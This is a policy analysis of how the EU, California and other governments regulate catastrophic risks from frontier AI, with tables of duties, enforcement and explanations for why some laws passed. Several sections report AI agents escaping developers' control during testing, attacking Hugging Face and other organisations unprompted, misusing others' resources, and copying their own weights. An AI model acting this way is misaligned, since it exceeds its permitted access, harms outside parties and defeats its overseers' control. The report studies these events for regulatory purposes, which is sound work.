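|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | EU: assess and mitigate systemic risks | Assess, mitigate; stop if the Commission orders it | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | General questions to developers; no order or fine |
| Cyberattack | EU: assess and mitigate systemic risks | Assess, mitigate; stop if the Commission orders it | European Commission | 3% or €15 million | Formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic; no order or fine |
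| Loss of control | EU: assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents | Disclose, assess, mitigate; stop if the Commission orders it | European Commission | 3% or €15 million | Formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic; no order or fine |
| Theft of model weights | EU: protect the model and its infrastructure | Mitigate | European Commission | 3% or €15 million | Questions to developers; no order or fine |
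| Dangerous use inside the developer before release | California: publish and follow a framework that covers internal use, and send the state summaries of risk assessments | Disclose | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | No known penalty |
| Irreversible release of open weights | None aimed at it; the EU's general duties apply | Assess, mitigate | European Commission | 3% or €15 million | No known use |
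| Extinction or superintelligence as such | None | None | None | None | No |

### Reasons for each classification

California's law is more explicit about CBRN weapons than the EU's. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help in making such weapons, while the EU names them only in a recital and in the Code of Practice. The EU's duty is still stronger, because EU law requires a developer to reduce the risk and lets the Commission take the model off the market. California requires a developer to publish its own safety rules and follow them. Schwab and colleagues found only one outright ban on help with CBRN weapons among 127 prohibitions in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions.

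Cyberattacks have the same classification, but the EU has used its powers more against them, because agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked other organisations. Schwab and colleagues found no ban on building a model with offensive cyber skills. That is partly reasonable, since a power company can use the same skills to find and fix flaws in its own software.

The US government has used a stronger power over such models at least once. According to CSIS, the government issued an export-control directive on 12 June 2026 that barred non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The directive imposed a partial duty to stop, since it restricted who could use the models but did not require changes to their capabilities. The table omits it because CSIS's analysis ends that month and does not show whether the directive still applied in December.

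The duty to report incidents is especially important for loss of control, because outsiders may not know that an agent has escaped. Governments have been slower to require the most obvious test, which is whether people can still stop the system. Schwab and colleagues found such tests in only four provisions, none of which binds a frontier developer. Three are in a framework for government agencies in New South Wales, and the fourth is in Indian guidelines.

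Protecting model weights counts as mitigation because the developer has to secure them, not just describe its security measures. The Commission's power to recall a model is of little use once the weights are stolen, since the thief will not comply.

California has the strongest clear duty on developers' internal use of their own models. Its law expressly covers that use, though it requires only disclosure. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's stricter duties also apply before release. If a court decided that they do, the EU would replace California in the table.

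OpenAI also has a duty under a binding agreement that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, signed when he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025. The agreement requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. The table omits it because it applies to only one company.

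No duty specifically addresses the release of open weights. The EU's duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks also apply to developers that publish their weights. But a recall cannot retrieve copies already downloaded, so only a check before publication would help. The EU does not require official approval before release.

No law specifically requires companies to prevent human extinction or forbids them from building AI that surpasses people. Existing laws cover some of the ways a disaster on that scale might begin. California's threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so a threat to everyone would qualify. But the maximum penalty for a violation does not increase with the number of people endangered.

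### The CSIS comparison

CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared nine frameworks as they stood in June 2026:

- six state bills: California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, Michigan's HB 4668 and Massachusetts's S 2630
- the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice
- the Seoul commitments
- a proposal by Anthropic for a law on transparency.

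No federal statute had created enforceable duties on these concerns by December 2026, but CSIS notes that the June 2026 federal draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had the same core elements as the state bills.

Four measures appear in all nine frameworks. A developer has to:

1. write a safety framework and put it into practice
2. publish the framework, often with parts redacted
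3. assess the model's dangerous capabilities
4. take steps to reduce the risks.

Every framework except Anthropic's proposal also includes security measures, such as protection for model weights. There was much less agreement on independent evaluation. New York and California removed it from their bills, while Illinois kept it.

The frameworks differ most in their scope:

- **Who has duties.** California's and New York's laws apply only to developers. Illinois's also places duties on auditors, and SB 1047 would have covered the operators of large computing clusters.
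- **Which models.** The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that three models had used more than 10²⁶ operations in training and about 15 had used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The EU's threshold would therefore cover about 18 models, and the state laws' threshold only three, all from OpenAI and xAI.
- **Which dangers.** All the state bills cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most also cover loss of control. The EU adds large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights.
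- **How much harm.** The current state bills set the threshold at 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The EU also counts serious disruption of infrastructure, breaches of rights and environmental harm.

CSIS concludes that the EU covers more models, risks and harms than any state law. That is right about the texts, but the agreement among the nine frameworks shows what legislators and companies were willing to write down more than what developers had to do. CSIS describes the most widely accepted measures as a "minimum common denominator". The nine include a vetoed bill, two bills that had not passed, two voluntary texts and a company's proposal. New York's and Illinois's laws do not apply until 2027, so by December 2026 SB 53 was the only one of the nine that was itself a law in force.

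### Whether disclosure is common and stopping rare

Few of the frameworks CSIS compared require developers to shut down or withhold a dangerous model. The newer state bills leave out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, and New York dropped its ban on risky releases. The Seoul commitments and the EU's Code include promises to withhold a dangerous model, but both are voluntary.

CSIS gives the example of Mythos, a model that Anthropic chose to offer only to vetted organisations because of its hacking skills. This was consistent with what the company had promised in Seoul, but CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that decision and that another company might have released the model.

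By December 2026, three governments had placed binding duties on frontier developers over catastrophic risk: the EU, South Korea and California. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, and South Korea's science minister can order a company to suspend what it is doing, but California has no comparable power. China's regulators can keep an AI service from the public, though mainly because of its content.

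Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating AI, but only six are in binding law. Of the 136, 90 provide for self-assessment. California's law does not prescribe any test.

The pattern therefore holds for disclosure but not for assessment. Only the EU and South Korea directly require frontier developers to assess these risks, and only they can stop a model. Governments willing to require tests also seem to want the power to act on bad results.

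### Whether misuse has better coverage than loss of control

American legislators addressed misuse before loss of control. All the state bills in CSIS's comparison cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but California's SB 53 was the first to add loss of control. New York and Illinois later added it to their bills.

Elsewhere the difference is small. Schwab and colleagues counted how many provisions on risk assessment mention each danger:

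| Danger | Provisions |
|---|---|
| Cyber risks | 21 |
| Manipulation and threats to democracy | 15 |
| CBRN weapons | 11 |
| Loss of control | 11 |
| Concentration of power | 5 |

As many provisions mention loss of control as mention CBRN weapons, which suggests that governments have not ignored loss of control, although a provision can mention several dangers and many of these texts are not binding. More prohibitions mention loss of control than CBRN weapons, mostly because of texts from the United Arab Emirates, such as its advisory principles on AI ethics.

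Older laws already cover some misuse. A person who uses a model to make a nerve agent commits a crime regardless of AI-specific laws, but criminal law is hard to apply when an AI agent acts without instructions.

The incident-reporting rules are also poorly suited to loss of control, since California's SB 53 excludes most escapes that hurt nobody. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack on Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

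As written, the laws cover misuse somewhat better than loss of control. The gap is widest in the United States, and it comes more from ordinary criminal law and from how the laws define an incident than from any omission of loss of control.

### Whether extinction appears only in speeches

None of the binding duties in the table mentions extinction, although several leaders did in 2023. There are a few partial exceptions:

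- Trump's order of September 2026 uses the term "super intelligence", but only as a new name for AI in general.
- The EU's Code requires signatories to report within five days if a model copies its own weights. Self-copying is one way in which people might permanently lose control.
- Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, quotes current and former employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". It also mentions recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build the next generation of models. These passages are part of the state's argument and do not create a duty.

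A law can reduce the risk of extinction only by preventing the events that might lead to it, because nobody could enforce a penalty afterward. A strong duty to keep models under control would do this without mentioning extinction. No law restricts recursive self-improvement or sets conditions that a company must meet before it builds AI that surpasses people, which is a more serious omission than the word "extinction".

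### How the tally changes when only enforced duties count

By early December, no authority was known to have fined a frontier developer under a law on catastrophic AI risk. California had gone furthest, but it used older laws. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards when it tested experimental models. The state says that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also accuses the company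 of misleading the public about its precautions and obstructing the investigation.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet decided the case.

Bonta sued under California's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state wants each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, to pay $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total would depend on what counts as a violation. If a court found 80 violations by each defendant, the penalty would be 80 × 2 ×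 $2,500 = $400,000. If it counted each of 100,000 misled customers as a violation by each defendant, the penalty would be $500 million.

The state has also asked a judge to order OpenAI to end the alleged unlawful practices and the danger to the public. This request could matter more than the money, because a judge who agreed could restrict how the company tests its models, which SB 53 does not let any official do.

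The next table shows how many of the seven concerns pass stricter and stricter tests.

| Test | Number | Concerns that pass |
|---|---|---|
| A binding duty aimed at the concern is in force | 5 | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, theft of weights, internal use |
| An authority is known to have used a frontier AI law to ask companies about it | 4 | Cyberattack, loss of control, theft of weights, internal use |
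| An authority has sued a developer over it under any law | 3 | Cyberattack, loss of control, internal use |
| An authority has sued or opened formal proceedings under a frontier AI law | 0 | None |
| An authority has fined a developer under a frontier AI law | 0 | None |

The second row relies on the EU's information requests. Mätzler notes that the AI Office titled the first ones "Simple request for information", although they were more complicated than the title suggests. The row includes internal use because the office asked about models that broke out during tests. It excludes CBRN weapons because the Commission's public description of its questions did not mention them. The office may still have asked about them, since developers of the largest models received extra questions on systemic risk.

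Misuse has the advantage on paper, but the stricter tests reverse it. Nearly all known enforcement concerns AI agents that attacked other organisations without being told to. Most of the 2023 warnings mentioned CBRN weapons, yet no authority is known to have acted against a developer over them. That may be good news, because there is no publicly known AI-assisted attack with such a weapon to act on.

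A complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, may test SB 53 more directly. The group alleges that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but did not do so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If that is true and the commitment was part of OpenAI's safety framework, the company may have broken its duty under SB 53 to follow that framework.

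Counting only fines would be too strict, because a law that every company obeyed would produce none, and the Commission had held its powers for only four months. But counting every duty on paper would be too generous, because an authority cannot enforce a duty if it never learns of the breach. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to California's investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27. The state got the higher figure through an investigation that began after the attack on Hugging Face had become public.

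## Why some warnings became law and others did not

The EU, South Korea and California have placed binding duties on frontier AI developers to address catastrophic risk. Britain, Canada and the US federal government have not, although their leaders and ministers have also warned about AI. People usually offer six explanations for the difference. A good explanation has to account for both the governments that imposed these duties and those that did not.

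### A bill already under way

The EU had been working on the AI Act for two years when the extinction statement appeared in May 2023, so legislators only had to add frontier models to it. Britain had just published a white paper that proposed no act. If already having a bill in progress was decisive, governments that had one in 2023 should now have a law, and the others should not.

Canada and California are exceptions to the pattern of early bills becoming law. Canada introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022, before the 2023 warnings, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended. California wrote its frontier AI bills after the warnings and had a law in force by January 2026.

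A bill's chances of surviving seem to matter more than its age. Unfinished bills lapse at the end of a session in Canada and every two years in the US Congress, while a European Commission proposal normally remains open until legislators adopt it or the Commission withdraws it. In California, Scott Wiener's party had a large majority, so he could introduce a milder bill after the veto.

### Executive action and its reversal

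A president can act quickly, but the next one can reverse the decision just as quickly, which is why the reporting duty Biden imposed ended in January 2025. Congress's failure to replace it needs a separate explanation.

Some measures have also lasted without a statute. Britain's AISI has operated under three prime ministers, and the American testing agreements remained in place after the change of president. Participation in both is voluntary, so companies had little reason to fight them. The weakness of executive orders even helped California, because Trump's December 2025 order could not cancel the state's law.

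### Lobbying and election money

If company money decided the outcome, strict bills would fail wherever the industry opposed them, and SB 1047 is the best example of such a failure. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, while xAI supported it and Anthropic came to favor it after changes. The public broadcaster KQED reported that OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento that spring. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, although nearly 80% of voters nationally supported it in a YouGov poll cited by Fortune (2024).

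Nobody can reliably say how much that campaign cost. Google's filing for the third quarter of 2024 listed more than 30 bills without breaking down its spending, according to the news site LAist. Wiener thought the company cared more about a bill on funding journalism.

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held about AI in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. Industry's access may have helped to soften the rules, but the final Act still contains binding duties backed by fines, even though France, Germany and Italy had asked for self-regulation.

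The figures for the 2026 US elections are much more reliable, because super PACs have to report their spending. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Two rival networks supplied the money. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national framework that overrides stricter state laws. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, it raised $80.8 million, mostly from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and Citation Needed's *Networks* identifies Anthropic as its main funder. Fortune (2026) reported that by late June, pro-safety groups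 had spent nearly $28 million and their opponents $22 million, which means that much of the industry's money was supporting regulation.

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), they spent $21.3 million for or against him, about 42% of their total for all the primaries. Most of the $21.3 million supported him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

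Leading the Future also failed in the competitive general election race where it spent the most. It spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina. By late October, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and Sledge's sources attributed this to the public's growing dislike of AI. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. That count combines the two industries, so it is only a rough measure of the results of AI spending.

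Democrats won control of Congress in the 2026 midterms, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. People who vote against a local data centre do not necessarily support testing whether AI models can help build bioweapons, but their opposition makes the industry a less useful political ally.

Companies also disagree about what the law should require. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require a government evaluation before a model's release but would not let the evaluator block it. The law would also override state laws on the same risks. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails the government's tests. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's proposal line by line.

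Lobbying explains what the California and New York laws contain better than it explains why they passed. Opponents got release bans removed from the bills and penalties reduced, but they could not prevent either law. The election spending came too late to explain why Congress did nothing in 2023 or 2024, though it could have later influenced members who feared becoming the next target.

### Fear of losing to China

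Ted Cruz mentioned China when he blocked Mark Warner's bill in September 2026, and many American politicians argue that safety rules would let China take the lead. If this fear were the main obstacle, the United States and China would avoid rules that slow developers down and adopt rules that protect their advantage.

Federal policy fits the first prediction, but California and China do not. California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, yet it was the first state to legislate. China makes companies pass a security assessment before they launch many public AI services.

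The second prediction fits the evidence less well. A government worried about China should want to stop Chinese spies from stealing model weights, yet no federal statute specifically requires frontier developers to protect their weights.

The US and Chinese governments see similar dangers in AI despite their rivalry. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) lists four that worry policymakers in both countries: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. It reports that in May the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced plans for a protocol with China to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. The commentary is too optimistic in places, and it wrongly counts Brazil among the countries that have passed a law.

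In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a voluntary framework in July 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, a model that crosses a "yellow line" needs extra protection, and one that crosses a "red line" can face limits on further development or release. A model crosses one of the red lines if it makes harmful biological agents easier to obtain.

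Fear of China is more convincing as a reason American politicians reject delays in particular. A regulator's veto could delay a developer by months, while a disclosure law takes only some staff time.

### The difficulty of measuring the danger

Legislators find it easier to require things that an official can check. Khan points out that nobody has agreed on how to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and that methods for cyber and CBRN risks are also unsettled. OpenAI's proposal would have CAISI develop the methods later with the companies it would be measuring. Transparency reports are much easier to require because companies already publish them and legislators can copy the format.

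Definitions cause similar trouble. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, but Khan notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident.

This explanation fits the spread of disclosure duties and the popularity of compute thresholds, which officials can check with arithmetic. But the EU requires developers to assess the risk of losing control of their models, even though no agreed test exists. Developers choose the method, and the AI Office can judge the result.

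The US order of June 2026 is a stronger counterexample. The government was developing its own classified tests for hacking and could soon have measured that danger fairly well, but it still let developers refuse to take part. Good tests make a legal duty easier to write, but politicians must also be willing to impose one.

### Harms with identifiable victims

Legislators have moved much faster when they could see who was being hurt. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced many sexualised images of real women and children. The European Commission's draft of the Digital Omnibus, published two months earlier, contained no ban on nudification apps, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. Legislators added one, and it has applied since 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the scandal. By comparison, more than three years passed between the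 European Parliament's first text on foundation models and the day the Commission could enforce the frontier rules.

The same contrast appears within the British government, which has no frontier AI bill but in 2026 took powers to bring chatbots under its online safety rules, after the Grok scandal and growing worry about children. KQED reported that when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he pointed out that he had already approved more than a dozen bills on specific risks. American states were generally willing to regulate AI. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, of which almost 150 became law, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

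Nudification apps and frontier models also differ in how much legitimate use they have. A nudification app has almost none, so legislators can ban it without deciding how much risk is acceptable. They would have to make that decision for a frontier model, which has millions of legitimate users.

California's bills on companion chatbots help separate the two factors. Parents had publicly blamed chatbots for their children's suicides, so there were victims, but the products were popular and the industry defended them. The trade group TechNet spent roughly $10,000 on more than a dozen digital ads against one bill, AB 1064, according to Tech Policy Press. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed that bill, which would have restricted children's access to many chatbots. He signed a milder one that requires safety protocols, which the victims' cases had helped to pass quickly.

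The EU, South Korea and California all legislated before any AI system had caused a catastrophe, so victims are not necessary either. The best explanation for who has a law is that some governments could get a bill through their legislature and others could not, or did not try. Company opposition, fear of delay and poor tests better explain why the American laws mostly require only disclosure.

### Whether promises harden into law

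Defenders of voluntary promises often argue that they prepare the way for law. The scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal developed a useful way to examine this claim. As Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, explain, Abbott and Snidal judge international agreements on three scales:

- **Obligation:** how far the text legally binds the parties.
- **Precision:** how exactly it describes what they must do.
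- **Delegation:** how much power it gives a third party to interpret and apply the rules.

Hard law is binding and precise, and it gives a third party authority to interpret and apply it. Soft law is weak on at least one of these, so a binding agreement can still be soft if it is so vague that the parties can do almost anything. Abbott and Snidal wrote that soft law is "sometimes designed as a way station to harder legalization" but is often the better choice in its own right. They did not claim that promises normally become law.

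The scales were meant for agreements between states, but they also work for rules on companies. The table compares the three texts that require or promise a safety framework.

| | Seoul commitments (2024) | EU Code (2025) | California's SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Voluntary | Voluntary, but a legal duty lies behind it | Binding |
| Dangers covered | "Severe risks", which each company defines | Four named risks, plus others the company identifies | Three named routes to mass harm |
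| Danger levels | Company sets thresholds | Company sets tiers and estimates when its models will pass the highest | Company sets thresholds |
| Changing the framework | Explain the change publicly | Tell the AI Office | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days |
| Delegation | None | AI Office | State attorney general |
| Holding back a dangerous model | Promised | Promised | Not required |

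In Seoul, major AI developers promised to adopt safety frameworks and to hold back dangerous models. California's legislators wrote only the first promise into law. The developers were already carrying it out, whereas the second could have forced them to give up a product.

The EU's Code instead fits a pattern described by Shaffer and Pollack, in which governments sometimes pass a binding law first and then use softer texts to fill in the details. In December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit, EU negotiators agreed on the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. That legal duty therefore did not come from the Seoul promises, though they may have influenced how the Code describes a framework.

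Other promises have a mixed record. Under Biden, parts of the White House commitments became a reporting duty that lasted about a year. Canada's code was supposed to lead to AIDA, which never became law. Britain has still not turned the testing promises of 2023 into law.

### Whether promises delay law

Companies' promises can also make a law seem less urgent. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this with experiments on American voters, environmental activists and government officials. When companies adopted fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes, all three groups became less likely to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

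*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an economic theory paper, reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. In the model, when companies can regulate themselves, the government saves on administration, but regulation takes longer to arrive.

These studies are not about AI, and the opposite effect is possible. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) considers the hypothesis that public support for a law grows after companies adopt a practice voluntarily. American opinion on AI does not suggest much complacency. After three years of company promises, nearly everyone in the Quinnipiac poll still wanted safety guardrails.

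Governments may be easier to reassure than voters. British ministers cited the companies' promises as a reason to wait. In California, companies that had promised to test for dangerous capabilities opposed a bill that would have required such tests, as the Transformer opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* complains.

Shaffer and Pollack add that governments sometimes promote soft law to undermine hard law, particularly when powerful states disagree. The White House accord could serve this purpose if American officials presented it as an alternative to the EU's rules, but there is no good evidence that they designed it for that. Cruz blocked Warner's bill on the day of the accord but did not cite the accord as his reason.

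A voluntary promise by AI companies can delay a law and later supply its wording. California took 16 months to turn the Seoul framework into a statute, which is a fairly short delay. Britain is still waiting for a law three years after the Bletchley summit. When governments accept a promise, they could limit the delay by setting a date after which they would introduce a bill. Neither the White House commitments nor Canada's code included such a date.

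### What RAND's experts expected

In January and February 2025, the think tank RAND asked 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy to judge how desirable and feasible 11 categories of legal and policy measures were for reducing the chance of an AI catastrophe (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*). The experts answered questions over three online rounds and could revise their views along the way, an approach called the Delphi method.

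The experts were not very hopeful about most of them, and by the end they had become more sceptical about feasibility. They thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures in the next five to ten years. Their ratings favoured the gentler options:

- **Most promising:** incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards.
- **Least promising:** mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards, and government restrictions on particular actors.

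Romanosky and colleagues conclude that progress may depend on states, companies and non-profits. They suggest well-designed disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws.

Events have mostly matched these expectations so far. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and the states have passed disclosure laws. Illinois is a partial exception, since it will require independent audits from 2028.

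The study still deserves some caution as a forecast. The panel was small and entirely American, and it answered as Trump took office, before AI agents began breaking into other organisations' computers. Its five-to-ten-year forecast period ends between 2030 and 2035, and the bills that members of Congress proposed in late 2026 are much stricter than anything the panel thought promising. The panel also rated audits and mandatory standards low partly because of doubts about whether they were desirable, not just because it expected politicians to lack courage.

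### Whether the gap is a failure

Some people think governments were right to hold back, because a law written too early makes today's mistaken ideas hard to remove. Shaffer and Pollack report a similar argument from legal scholars, who find that hard law works badly when conditions are uncertain and rules need frequent change. Newsom also called adaptability "critical as we race to regulate a technology still in its infancy" in his veto message, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi.

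Two other states copied SB 53's definition of a safety incident, which did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Khan warns that Congress could make a worse mistake by overriding state laws before CAISI has working tests, which would remove the old rules before the new ones could function.

The best reply is that legislators can plan for their mistakes, and the EU, New York and California have all included ways to review or update their rules. Doing nothing also has lasting effects, because companies' own frameworks become the standard by default. After the Hugging Face attack, California at least had a law to amend, while Britain would have to write a new one.

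Others think waiting for proof is too dangerous, because the proof might be a catastrophe. In late 2025, Saeri, Westerman and colleagues asked 272 international experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, also over three rounds, for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts judged that 18 of the 24 had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years on current trends, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. These are opinions rather than measurements, but a far smaller chance of catastrophe would normally justify precautions.

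The same study helps explain why companies might not take enough precautions on their own. The experts thought that AI developers and governments had the most responsibility for reducing the risks, while users and the public would suffer most of the harm. Peter Slattery, an MIT researcher, told MIT Sloan that competition gives laboratories and governments little incentive to slow down or spend enough on safety. Legislation is also slow. The EU took more than five years to go from its first proposal to enforceable rules on frontier models, so a government that starts after a disaster could still be years away from enforceable rules when the next one happens.

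The strongest answer to this argument is that people can know a danger is serious without knowing which rule would reduce it. RAND's experts were worried enough to study catastrophes but still doubted that mandatory audits and standards would help. A bad rule could reassure the public while changing little, or slow careful developers more than reckless ones.

That is a good reason to wait before setting a precise limit on what models may do, since the tests for such a limit are still poor, but a weak reason to go without mandatory incident reports or a legal right for government experts to test models. These rules are easy to repeal if they turn out to be useless, and they would produce much of the evidence that cautious legislators want. The British government and the US Congress had a fair excuse for not having them in 2023, but that excuse became much harder to accept after the summer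 of 2026, when outsiders discovered some of the escapes before the companies disclosed them.
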